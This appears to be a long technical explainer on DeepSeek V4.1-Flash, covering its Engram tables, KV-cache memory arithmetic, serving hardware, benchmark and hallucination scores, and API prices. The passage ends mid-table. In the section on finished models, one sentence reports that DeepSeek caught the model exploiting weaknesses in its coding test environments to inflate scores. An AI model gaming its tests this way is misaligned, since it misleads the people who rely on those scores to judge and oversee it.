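### How Engram looks up a token

Engram stores learned vectors for short token sequences, so the model can look up common patterns instead of computing them in its layers. It has two modules, at layers 1 and 14, each with its own tables.

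Take the sentence "The test failed because it expected 12", and treat each word as one token. When the model processes "expected", each module does the following:

1. It takes the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end there, which are "it expected", "because it expected" and "failed because it expected".
2. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function turns the sequence into a row number, and always gives the same number for the same sequence.
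3. It reads one row from each of 3 × 8 = 24 tables. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers.
4. A learned gate decides, from the context, how much of the result to add to the token's vector.

Possible sequences far outnumber rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. DeepSeek gave each table a different prime number of rows, so two sequences are very unlikely to share a row in all eight tables. The gate can also suppress a result that doesn't fit the context.

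These dimensions reproduce the parameter count in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*:

2 modules × 24 tables × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 196.6 billion

The tables take up about 189 GiB (203 GB) including their scale factors, which is the size LMSYS gives. vLLM's figure of 183 GiB leaves out the scale factors, which add one byte for every 32 numbers.

For each token, the model reads only 48 rows of this, each 264 bytes (256 numbers and eight scales), or 12.7 kilobytes in total. The 16 billion parameters active for an output token take up at least 8 gigabytes, more than 600,000 times as much.

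### Why the tables can sit in host memory

A server can keep Engram in slower memory because the tokens alone determine which rows it will need. It can start fetching those rows as soon as it has the tokens. It cannot do this for the experts, because a router selects them using a vector that the model has only just computed.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's servers fetch the rows in the background while the processor works on other layers. Only the computation in layer 0 can hide the fetching delay for the module at layer 1, but the servers have more time to fetch rows for the module at layer 14.

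LMSYS compared the two placements on four of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. With Engram in host memory, the server could hold 36 percent more cache. Decode speed and the wait for the first token were about the same, and all 28 test answers matched.

The 36 percent applies to processors with a lot of HBM. Moving the tables frees 189 ÷ 4 = 47 GiB on each processor, which implies that each had about 131 GiB for cache beforehand. An H200 has only 131 GiB of HBM in total. On four H200s, the remaining weights take up 81.2 GiB on each processor, so adding 47 GiB of Engram would leave almost nothing for the cache. The H200 section of vLLM's guide says the move frees 23.6 GiB per processor, but that figure is for tables split over eight processors. Elsewhere the guide gives 47.2 GiB for a split over four.

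Host placement has several costs:

- The server needs another 203 gigabytes of DRAM, on top of any host memory it uses for the cache.
- The rows are scattered across huge tables, and just working out where each one is in memory can slow the reads. Larger memory pages help, but in LMSYS's test they were not available for tables shared by all four processors.
- LMSYS therefore gave each processor a quarter of the tables, so the processors had to combine their results after every lookup.

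During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek keeps the tables in the processors' own memory to avoid running out of host memory.

Even with the Engram tables in host memory, the model does not fit on some servers. vLLM's developers tried to run it this way on two AMD MI300X processors with 192 GiB each. The remaining weights took up roughly 145 GiB per processor. After vLLM also set aside working memory, it calculated that −13.51 GiB was left for the cache and did not start.

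HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a similar problem. The company runs two copies of a model on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, so that one can keep working while engineers test the other. Each copy gets four GPUs with 382 GiB of memory in total, but the V4.1-Flash files take up 475 GiB. Storing Engram in four bits would save about 98 GB, which HelixML considered too little to leave practical working room. If the company put Engram in host memory and the other weights took up 81 GiB per GPU, as on the H200s, each GPU would have about 14 GiB left for cache and working memory.

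### When does the new model need less HBM?

V4.1-Flash needs less HBM than V4-Flash once the saving on the cache exceeds the extra memory for the weights. The number of tokens at which this happens is

break-even tokens = extra weights in HBM ÷ bytes of cache saved per token

The saving is 3,471 − 890 = 2,581 bytes per token, using the formats in DeepSeek's reports. Some outside evidence supports the 3,471-byte figure. Umans' *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes a production service in which the cache of a 446,000-token session took up 1.72 gigabytes, or about 3,860 bytes per token. V4-Flash's layout gives the same result with 584-byte main entries and FP8 indexer keys, including the sliding windows.

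If Engram is in HBM, V4.1-Flash needs 510.3 − 167 = 343.3 gigabytes more for its weights. If Engram is in host memory, it needs 510.3 − 202.7 − 167 = 140.6 gigabytes more. The break-even points are therefore

- 343.3 billion ÷ 2,581 ≈ 133 million tokens with Engram in HBM
- 140.6 billion ÷ 2,581 ≈ 54 million tokens with Engram in host memory

HBM can therefore hold about 7,400 or 3,000 sessions at once if each is 18,000 tokens long, as in the earlier example. It can hold 127 or 52 sessions at the maximum length of about one million tokens.

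The next table shows how many tokens of cache fit into a server of a given size. Real servers will hold fewer, because the figures are for a server that uses all its HBM for weights and cache and stores everything only once.

| Server | HBM | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash, Engram in HBM | V4.1-Flash, Engram in host memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H200s | 564 GB | 114 million | 60 million | 288 million |
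| Four GB200s | 768 GB | 173 million | 290 million | 517 million |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 277 million | 694 million | 922 million |

On four H200s, V4.1-Flash holds about half as many tokens as V4-Flash if Engram takes up HBM, and 2.5 times as many if it doesn't. The advantage approaches the full factor of 3.9 only on much larger systems, where the weights are a small part of the total.

Many servers keep several copies of the cache, which lowers the break-even point. In tensor parallelism, a common way of running a large model, the processors split each layer's matrices and work on the same requests together. With ordinary attention, they can also split the cache, because each processor handles some of the heads and needs only their keys and values. In DeepSeek's models, all heads read the same entries. Tensor parallelism therefore duplicates the latent entries on every processor, according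 to a vLLM post on serving DeepSeek-V3 and related models.

With four copies of the cache, V4.1-Flash saves four times as much HBM per token, so the break-even falls to 33 million tokens with Engram in HBM and 14 million with Engram in host memory. The copies waste memory with both models, though less with V4.1-Flash, so the lower break-even is not a reason to use tensor parallelism.

Alternatively, each processor can handle attention for its own requests, and the server can spread only the experts across processors. The server then stores each session's cache once, but every processor needs its own copy of the attention weights. For V4.1-Flash, these and the other dense parts come to about 12 gigabytes.

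### Why vLLM needs 2,070 bytes per token

The break-even points above assume DeepSeek's cache format, which takes 890 bytes per token. Other serving software may need more space. The earlier figure of 2,070 bytes per token for vLLM comes from a server with four H200s that uses tensor parallelism and keeps Engram in host memory. Each H200 has 38.5 GiB for the cache, which holds about 20 million tokens.

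The copies do not explain this gap, because 2,070 bytes per token is the size of one copy. Each of the four processors holds the cache for the same 20 million tokens, so the server uses about 8,300 bytes of HBM per token in total.

Most of the gap very probably comes from the number format. vLLM's settings for Blackwell processors select an FP8 cache, although the guide does not name the format for the H200. In vLLM's FP8 format, a main entry for V4-Flash takes 584 bytes. The guide mentions FP4 indexer keys for Blackwell processors and AMD's MI355X but not for the H200, so the H200 figure probably includes FP8 keys of 132 bytes. V4.1-Flash stores 2.5 entries per token, which gives

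2.5 × (584 + 132) = 1,790 bytes per token

This leaves about 280 bytes per token unexplained. The sliding windows take up 40 × 128 × 584 bytes, or 3 megabytes per session. They would fill the gap if vLLM's count was based on sessions of about 11,000 tokens, but in sessions of a million tokens they add only 3 bytes per token. Padding is another possible cause, because vLLM's cache manager gives all types of attention the same page size, and its first layout for V4 wasted memory on padding (vLLM, 2026). vLLM does not publish a breakdown for V4.1-Flash, so the 280 bytes could come from either source or from something else.

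With these extra bytes, V4.1-Flash's smaller cache per token only makes up for its larger weights on this server. Each of the four H200s has about 120 GiB for weights and cache together. V4-Flash's weights would take up 39 GiB of that if the processors split them evenly, or about 48 GiB with the same overhead as V4.1-Flash. At the 3,860 bytes per token from Umans' service, the rest would hold 20 to 22 million tokens, compared with about 20 million for V4.1-Flash. At DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token, V4.1-Flash would hold 46 million in the same space.

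The estimate for V4-Flash is probably a little high, because it leaves out any padding in vLLM's memory pool. Its cache can also take far more space on other hardware. vLLM's guide to the older model reports a test on eight Huawei Ascend 910B4 processors, where 16.93 GiB per processor held only 887,046 tokens, or about 20,500 bytes per token. That is nearly six times the figure derived from DeepSeek's report. The test used a version of vLLM for Ascend processors, and the guide does not explain the difference.

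Some options that speed up the model leave less memory for the cache. On four AMD MI325X processors, a decode program that is faster for small numbers of requests keeps extra copies of some weights, raising the memory for weights from 98.9 to 170.1 GiB per processor. The server still had room for 11.18 million tokens. On the smaller MI300X, the same option would leave less than 3 GiB for the cache, so it is off in vLLM's guide.

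### Speed tests on large servers

LMSYS published its tests at the model's launch, so it used the September weights. vLLM says its measurements also come from those weights and that it has not repeated them with the October ones. The memory results should carry over, because the 1017 update has the same architecture and file size. The speed results could change somewhat, because DSpark's drafts save more time when the main model accepts more of them, and how many it accepts depends on the weights.

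With batches of eight prompts, decoder replay raised prefill throughput 1.56-fold on eight H200s and 1.37-fold on four GB300s.

vLLM's developers tested whether a server can save the cache and use it again later. They ran the model on four H200s with a context limit of 16,384 tokens. The server reloaded the cache three times from host memory and three times from files after a restart, and the answers matched the originals each time. This is a test of correctness on short texts, and gives no evidence about how fast a large store would be.

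Most public speed comparisons use InferenceX, a set of benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a version for coding agents, with many-turn sessions and contexts of up to one million tokens. In these sessions, more than 95 percent of the input is already in the cache, compared with 69 percent in the short example session. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for this kind of work.

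The company doubleAI used AgentX to test its serving software for V4.1-Flash on NVIDIA's B200 processors. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same processor type, and twice the speed per user with more than a hundred simultaneous sessions. It also says the B200 results beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. doubleAI has a commercial interest in these figures, but they show how much software affects speed when the model and processor stay the same.

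EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports 848 tokens per second for one agent on a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 processors, up from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. The hardware had not changed, so the 42 percent gain probably comes mostly from better software. The figure measures how fast one agent receives its text, not how much the whole rack can produce.

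In InferenceX throughput tests on AMD's MI355X, the server assumes that each round of DSpark drafting yields 3.51 tokens on average, instead of checking the drafts against the main model. This makes runs easier to compare, but real users may see a different speed. A separate accuracy test does check the drafts.

vLLM's settings for these benchmarks give a better idea of memory needs than the speeds do. On two B200s with 64 or 128 simulated agents, the server moves part of the cache to host memory and sets aside 32 GiB per processor for it. The weights without Engram already take up at least 154 gigabytes of each processor, so little HBM remains. Even a cache of this size can run out of room on a small server.

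The largest configuration serves 10,888 simulated agents with 64 GB300 processors, half for prefill and half for decode. The decode processors keep the Engram tables in HBM. The tables are split over all 32 of them and take up only about 6 GiB on each, so moving the tables to host memory would gain little.

### DeepSeek's own servers

DeepSeek spreads the model even more widely, using 64 to 128 processors together for decode, according to *DeepInfer* (2026), a Korean summary of DeepSeek's notes on its serving software. With 64 processors, each holds less than 5 gigabytes of experts and their scale factors, plus about 12 gigabytes of attention weights and other dense parts. If Engram is in host memory, the weights take up roughly 16 gigabytes per processor, less than a tenth of a GB200's HBM.

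A processor with 120 gigabytes left for the cache could then hold 135 million tokens in DeepSeek's format. That is already more than the whole group needs to break even with Engram in HBM. For DeepSeek's own service, the larger weights therefore hardly matter, and the HBM per session falls by nearly the full factor of 3.9. A company with four H200s may save no memory with the same model.

According to the same notes, the persistent cache has about 100 pebibytes of storage, or 113 million gigabytes, which is enough for 127 trillion tokens at 890 bytes each. One cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, or 465 trillion in the 72 hours for which DeepSeek keeps the global KV. If the store serves one such cluster and holds one copy of everything, no more than 27 percent of those tokens can be new. That is plausible for agents, because at AgentX's hit rate of 95 percent, the new input tokens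 from three days would fill less than a fifth of the store.

Outsiders cannot run this storage system because DeepSeek published only the part of DeepInfer that processes requests offline. DeepSeek has not released the software that manages the cache for the live service.

### Desktop and self-built machines

For a single user, the main problem is finding enough memory of any kind to hold the weights. NVIDIA's DGX Station, a desktop machine with one GB300, has 252 gigabytes of HBM and 496 gigabytes of slower memory attached to its main processor. In vLLM's set-up, the slower memory holds Engram and 60 GiB of experts. The remaining HBM has room for 3.09 million tokens of cache, nearly three sessions of maximum length.

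This machine produced 90.5 tokens per second for one request and about 420 for 16 requests together, or 26 each. Moving another 10 GiB of the experts out of HBM makes room for the cache of additional long sessions but slows a single request by about 10 percent.

Nick Mermiges, a trial lawyer in South Carolina, built a much cheaper server from used NVIDIA V100s, a processor from 2017. An earlier version had eight V100s and a terabyte of host memory. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* reports that it ran 80 percent of the model in the four-bit NVFP4 format. It generated legal text at 86 to 106 tokens per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Brutális AI-szervert épített egy amerikai ügyvéd* (2026).

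Mermiges then extended the server to 12 V100s, at a total cost of $9,450. Downing (2026), in *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s*, reports that it now runs every expert in NVFP4 and reaches up to 184 tokens per second on code. With long documents, the server starts answering in about half the time it took before. These speeds are for one request at a time, so they don't show how the server would perform with a whole office using it at once.

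In *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), the company Axel Labs describes a filmed run of the October weights, in their original formats, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The program used 468 GiB of host memory, which held nearly all of the model. Asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model wrote 6,862 tokens at 78.8 tokens per second, after a 4.5-second wait for the first. For an output of that length, V4.1-Flash's cache takes up about 9 megabytes in DeepSeek's format, compared with 27 for V4-Flash. The smaller cache saved 18 megabytes on a machine that needed about 500 gigabytes for the weights.

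## Does the compression make the model less accurate?

V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Flash on most benchmarks while using about a quarter as much cache, so if compression reduced accuracy, other changes more than made up for it. DeepSeek says each technique reduces accuracy only slightly, but it publishes no scores with and without each technique. The available tests suggest that the hallucinations mentioned in the Tom's Hardware headline have little to do with the cache.

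### What DeepSeek reports about each technique

Researchers normally measure this kind of accuracy loss with an ablation, which compares two versions of a model that differ in only one component. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the outcomes in words.

| Technique | Effect on accuracy, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Main KV in FP4 | "only marginal performance degradation" |
| FP4 without the second scale | No measurable loss |
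| Sharing caches and selections between layers (CSA2) | No result of its own; cites earlier work in which sharing was effective |
| Decoder's global KV computed from the encoder's output (CED) | Comparable to the baseline |
| Encoder bounded replay | Barely affects answer quality |
| Decoder bounded replay | Negligible |

DeepSeek does not say which benchmarks or text lengths these descriptions are based on, so "marginal" could mean 0.1 points or 2 points.

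FP4 can seriously reduce accuracy if nothing compensates for the rounding, as Ni and colleagues found when they tested it on Kimi K3. DeepSeek compensated for the rounding during training. Its researchers left the sliding windows in FP8, so they must have seen some loss there with FP4, but they don't say how much.

The outside evidence on cache sharing comes from much milder cases. Brandon and colleagues got their good result when pairs of layers shared a cache, whereas 20 layers share one in the upper half of V4.1-Flash. Leng and colleagues' CED models were tiny and had short contexts.

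Outsiders could measure some of these effects because the weights are public. SGLang stores the main KV in FP4 and some of vLLM's settings use FP8, so they could run the same questions on the same weights in both formats. Operators can also switch bounded replay on and off in SGLang. Measuring the loss from sharing caches between layers would require training a second model from scratch, because the published weights lack the matrices that the other layers would need to compute their own caches.

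### Decoder replay on competition mathematics

LMSYS published one comparison of this kind. Its developers ran the model on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students, with decoder replay off and then on. The model gave 453 correct answers out of 480 (94.4 percent) both times.

This is reassuring but weak evidence, mainly because the prompts are short. An AIME problem is usually a single paragraph. If the prompt has 128 tokens or fewer, the server runs the decoder on all of it, and replay changes nothing. In a 200-token prompt, the decoder skips only the first 72 tokens.

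The answers, by contrast, averaged between 4,600 and 11,400 tokens in DeepSeek's own tests on AIME 2026, depending on how much reasoning the user requested. After the first 128 tokens of an answer, the decoder's windows hold only entries for the model's own output, which passed through all 40 layers in the normal way. The model therefore writes at least 97 percent of an average answer after the replayed entries have left the windows.

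A long agent session is a much harder test of the approximation than an AIME prompt. Suppose a tool returns 500 tokens of test output, and the line "expected 12, got 21" is 300 tokens before the end. If the decoder ran on the whole output, its layers could pass that information forward from window to window. With replay, the decoder never processes the line, and its layers can reach it only by selecting it from the global KV. AIME prompts rarely create this situation.

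If the 480 answers were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about three points between two equally good settings, so the test could easily miss a real loss of one or two points. The test also leaves out encoder replay, and it can't detect errors from FP4 or from shared selections because both runs used them. LMSYS says that the quality of bounded replay "must be evaluated empirically".

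### The base models

DeepSeek also compares whole models. The table shows some of its results for the base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not post-training. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
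| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | Word problems in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| LongBench-V2 | Questions about long texts | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

DeepSeek treats differences of up to 0.3 points as ties. By that rule, V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash on 11 of the 16 text benchmarks, ties on one and loses on four. Three of the losses are under one point, and the fourth, on MGSM, is larger. Against V4-Pro, it wins on four and loses on 12. DeepSeek describes the new model as "fully on par with its predecessors", which is generous, at least in comparison with V4-Pro.

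LongBench-V2 is the most relevant benchmark here because its questions depend on the cache. V4.1-Flash scored only half a point higher than V4-Flash, a difference of two or three questions out of 503, which could easily be chance. On SimpleQA-Verified, which needs almost no context, it gained 12 points. Compression may have kept the model from improving at reading long texts as it did at much else. But its score also fell on MGSM, whose prompts are short, so scores can stagnate or fall for reasons unrelated to long contexts.

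The LongBench-V2 score very probably doesn't reflect all of the compression. DeepSeek introduced FP4 for the main KV and the decoder's candidate pool only in post-training, so the base model was most likely tested without it. DeepSeek reports no comparable test for the finished model, whose main results cover reasoning, agents, security and images but not reading long documents. This omission is surprising for a model designed around long contexts.

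DeepSeek's researchers also measured how well the base models predict text from internal documents, private code and academic material. They used bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. V4.1-Flash had the lowest score on every set, with improvements of 5 to 10 percent. This suggests that the compression doesn't broadly damage the model's predictions. However, newer training data could also have helped, and an average over a whole text can hide rare failures to find one distant passage.

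### The finished models

The gains are much larger after post-training, especially in tests where the model works as an agent.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 37.8 | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.5 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
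| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder tasks) | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 37.7 | 43.2 | 54.8 |

V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash on every benchmark for which DeepSeek gives both scores. It also beats V4-Pro on all but GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam without tools. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters and probably stores more facts in them, which would explain both exceptions. V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam when the models can use tools to look things up.

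These tests exercise the cache. DeepSeek allowed contexts of up to one million tokens in its coding tests. Scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has very long tasks, kept rising when the researchers extended the maximum context in training to that length. The model can evidently use a long history despite the small cache.

But an agent can score well on benchmarks despite errors in reading that history, because it has chances to correct them. If it misremembers a line of code, it can open the file again, and if it writes the wrong value, a failing test may reveal the mistake. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a long contract has no such test to reveal an error. Benchmark scores can also be too high because the model exploits weaknesses in the test environment. DeepSeek caught it doing this even after removing obvious shortcuts from its coding tests.

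### Size, data and training changed at the same time

Comparing V4.1-Flash with V4-Flash cannot isolate the effect of compression on accuracy, because DeepSeek changed nearly everything else as well. V4.1-Flash is much larger, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. DeepSeek also added recent code to the training data and filtered out poor machine translations and text written by weaker models.

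Post-training changed mainly in scale. DeepSeek automatically generated large numbers of practice tasks, many based on work earlier models had failed at. In the release note, DeepSeek (2026) credits the benchmark results to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. In the technical report, it attributes essentially all of the post-training gains to better tasks and practice environments.

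The 1017 update improved the model through training alone, with no change to the architecture. DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3 percent in five weeks. That 11-point gain is nearly half of the 24-point difference between V4-Flash and the September version. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, also found a substantial improvement. Its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the update 45 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, compared with 39 for the September model on the same version of the index.

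V4-Flash's new post-training in July had a similar effect. The cache did not change, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rise of 370 points, from 1,189 to 1,559, on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work. The scores are Elo ratings, which are based on direct comparisons. In September, V4.1-Flash, with a quarter of the cache, scored 1,632 on the same version of the test, 73 points more, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*.

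Test settings also affect scores. DeepSeek ran the same weights on DeepSWE in eight configurations of agent software, and the scores ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 percent. Lowering the reasoning effort from 100 to 25, on DeepSeek's scale, reduced the score from 74.2 to 66.0 percent. If compression lowers the score by a point or two, comparisons between whole models could not reveal it among differences this large.

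### How often does the model hallucinate?

According to Ferreira's headline, the model's "low running costs come at a price", so a reader could easily conclude that the small cache causes the hallucinations. The article's web address contains a different comparison, that the model is more prone to hallucination than "proprietary competitors".

The most useful independent test is AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, generated by a language model from academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model taking the test gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones, and gets nothing for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis chose this scoring because most tests do not penalise wrong answers, which rewards models, and the companies that train them, for guessing.

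If *a* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and *h* is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, then

score = 100 × (*a* − *h* × (1 − *a*))

Artificial Analysis calls *h* the hallucination rate. For the July version of V4-Flash, it reports an accuracy of 37 percent and a hallucination rate of 84 percent, so the score is 37 − 0.84 × 63 = −16. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. The model gives a wrong answer to 84 percent of these and declines to answer the other 16 percent.

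The next table sets DeepSeek's scores beside the size of each model's global KV, as derived earlier.

| Model | Global KV, bytes per token | AA-Omniscience score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 48,068 | −21 | – |
| V4-Pro, April | about 5,000 | −10 | 94% |
| V4-Flash, April | 3,471 | −23 | 96% |
| V4-Flash, July | 3,471 | −16 | 84% |
| V4.1-Flash, September | 890 | −5 | – |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The September score comes from its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*, which compares the model with Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines.

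V4.1-Flash has the smallest cache and the best score in the table. Its hallucination rate can't be calculated from the score alone, because different combinations of *a* and *h* give −5. If the rate stayed at 84 percent, accuracy rose from 37 to about 43 percent. If accuracy stayed at 37 percent, the rate fell to about 67 percent. The jump in SimpleQA-Verified between the base models suggests accuracy rose at least somewhat.

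V4.1-Flash's score of −5 means that its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones by five percentage points, so it answered at most 52.5 percent of the questions incorrectly. The July version of V4-Flash answered about 53 percent incorrectly, so V4.1-Flash gave no more wrong answers than its predecessor.

This comparison is slightly uncertain because the grading changed between the two tests. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades AA-Omniscience and two other benchmarks. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point.

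V4.1-Flash scores lower than three models from other companies. Thinking Machines' Inkling scores 2, and Grok 4.5, a proprietary model, scores 25. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* gives K3 a score of 20. The article's claim about proprietary competitors is therefore fair for Grok 4.5, but V4.1-Flash also trails Inkling and K3, which are open-weight models.

### Does the compression cause the hallucinations?

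Compression is unlikely to cause the errors that AA-Omniscience measures. The test measures how well the model recalls facts from its parameters, whereas the cache holds only the question and whatever the model has written since. Damage to the cache could disrupt the model's reasoning about a question, but it couldn't remove a fact from the parameters.

Earlier DeepSeek models also provide evidence against a link. V3.2 had 54 times as much cache per token as V4.1-Flash and a much lower score. V4-Flash already had a hallucination rate of 96 percent in April, before DeepSeek introduced CSA2 or stored the main KV in FP4. The rate fell to 84 percent in July with the same architecture and unchanged accuracy, so post-training alone can make a model decline to answer more often. Whether a model guesses or declines seems to depend mostly on what its training rewards.

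The case for a link is stronger for another kind of hallucination, in which the model gets something wrong about text it has been given. Suppose an agent read a settings file 200,000 tokens ago that limits a request to 30 seconds, and now has to write code that respects the limit. If the indexer in layer 20 gives the line with that limit a low score, none of the decoder layers can read it from their global KV. The encoder's layers may still find it, but if they miss it too, the model may fill in a plausible value, such as 60 seconds, which looks to a user like any other hallucination.

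DeepSeek's researchers write that selection errors in CSA2 and the approximate windows in bounded replay could reduce the model's capabilities in cases they haven't tested. They don't name FP4 rounding as a risk. They saw no systematic loss in their internal tests, but say that the limits of the new design "have yet to be fully characterized". They plan more tests of retrieval from long texts and of sessions resumed from the cache.

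Artificial Analysis' long-context benchmark, AA-LCR v1.1, comes closer to measuring this kind of error because it tests reasoning about long texts. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about professional documents.

| Model | AA-LCR v1.1 | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 89% | 22% |
| V4.1-Flash | 84% | 13% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79% | 19% |
| Inkling | 77% | 13% |

V4.1-Flash scores 84 percent on AA-LCR, beating Grok 4.5 and Inkling and coming within five points of K3, a much larger model with a larger cache per token. A model that regularly failed to use distant text would be unlikely to score that high. V4.1-Flash does less well on GDP.pdf, but poor handling of page images could also explain that, as could the strict scoring, which requires an answer to meet every criterion. Neither benchmark shows what the same model would have scored with an uncompressed cache.

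The 1017 update scores six points higher on the Intelligence Index, but the gain could come from any of the index's ten benchmarks, which include AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR. The higher score therefore doesn't help to show whether the compression makes the model less accurate.

A direct test would be to hide specific facts at different depths in texts of up to a million tokens and ask the model to quote them or say that it can't find them. Running this test on the same weights with FP4 and FP8 caches, and with replay on and off, would show how many false quotations each technique adds. Some sessions would need to resume just after an important passage, because the approximate windows differ most from the exact ones there.

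## What does the smaller cache do to the cost of serving?

When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it cut its price for cached input by 57 percent. A long agent session became about 38 percent cheaper, and cheaper cache hits account for 60 percent of that saving. But the same session cost less still in July, before DeepSeek raised its prices in August, even though the cache was four times as large then. Prices depend on demand and competition as well as on memory.

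### How memory turns into cost

A provider pays for its servers by the hour, whether or not anyone is using them, so

cost per token = cost of the servers per hour ÷ tokens processed per hour

A smaller cache lets the same servers process more tokens, mainly because more sessions fit into HBM. Suppose a processor costs $4.50 an hour and has 120 gigabytes of HBM left for the cache. A session of 200,000 tokens takes up 697 megabytes with V4-Flash and 181 megabytes with V4.1-Flash, including the sliding windows, so the processor can hold 172 sessions with the old model and 663 with the new one. If memory is the only limit, keeping one session in HBM costs 2.6 cents an hour with V4-Flash and 0.7 cents with V4.1-Flash.

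The actual gain is smaller if something other than memory limits the number of sessions first. The processor still has to compute every output token, so with 663 sessions generating text at once, each user might get text too slowly.

A smaller cache also takes less time to move, both from storage after a cache hit and between machines. DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, so the cache has to reach the decode machines before the model can start generating output. At ten gigabytes per second, moving the global KV for 200,000 tokens takes 69 milliseconds with V4-Flash and 18 with V4.1-Flash. An agent may need such a transfer at every step.

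Finally, with one-eighth as much to store, the provider can use the same drives to keep each session's cache eight times as long, or to hold eight times as many sessions. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of about 4,300 coding sessions by 43 developers, most cache misses happened because the cache had expired while the developer was reading, thinking or typing. Reprocessing text after misses took 3.8 times as much prefill as processing new text.

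A long context still adds to the cost of serving after a cache hit, because the model has to read the cache as it writes. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy used by a typical request from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, run on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The KV cache accounted for 13 times as much energy as in an ordinary chat request, and reusing the cache from earlier requests did not reduce this. V4.1-Flash reads only part of its cache for each token, so its costs should rise less steeply as the context grows. But a long context still makes output tokens more expensive, and a smaller cache should reduce that cost too.

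### DeepSeek's prices since July

DeepSeek's API customers pay separate prices for cache hits, new input (cache misses) and output. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and period | Cache hits | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
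| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The first row comes from DeepSeek's page for developers and the next two from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) gives the prices for V4.1-Flash. The yuan prices that DeepSeek announced on 9 September, reported in TMTPost's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026), have the same ratios. Output costs four times as much as new input, and a cache hit costs one-fiftieth as much as new input.

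The 1017 update did not change these prices, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). At the end of November, the software company Merge listed the same prices in its catalogue entry *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

Off-peak prices are half the peak prices. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reported in August that the peak price applies from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Weekends are always off-peak, so the peak price applies for 35 of the 168 hours in a week. An office in New York that works from nine to five always pays the off-peak price.

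The August price increase was large even though V4-Flash's cache took exactly as many bytes per token as before. The reseller APIYI (2026) calculates that peak prices were 3.1 to 5 times the old flat prices, with the largest increase on cache hits. DeepSeek says its peak and off-peak prices "balance demand", so the servers were probably too busy during Chinese office hours.

In September, by contrast, the size of each price cut roughly followed the changes in the model. The price cuts in the next table come from DeepakNess' blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*.

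| Charge | Change in price | Change in what each token needs |
|---|---|---|
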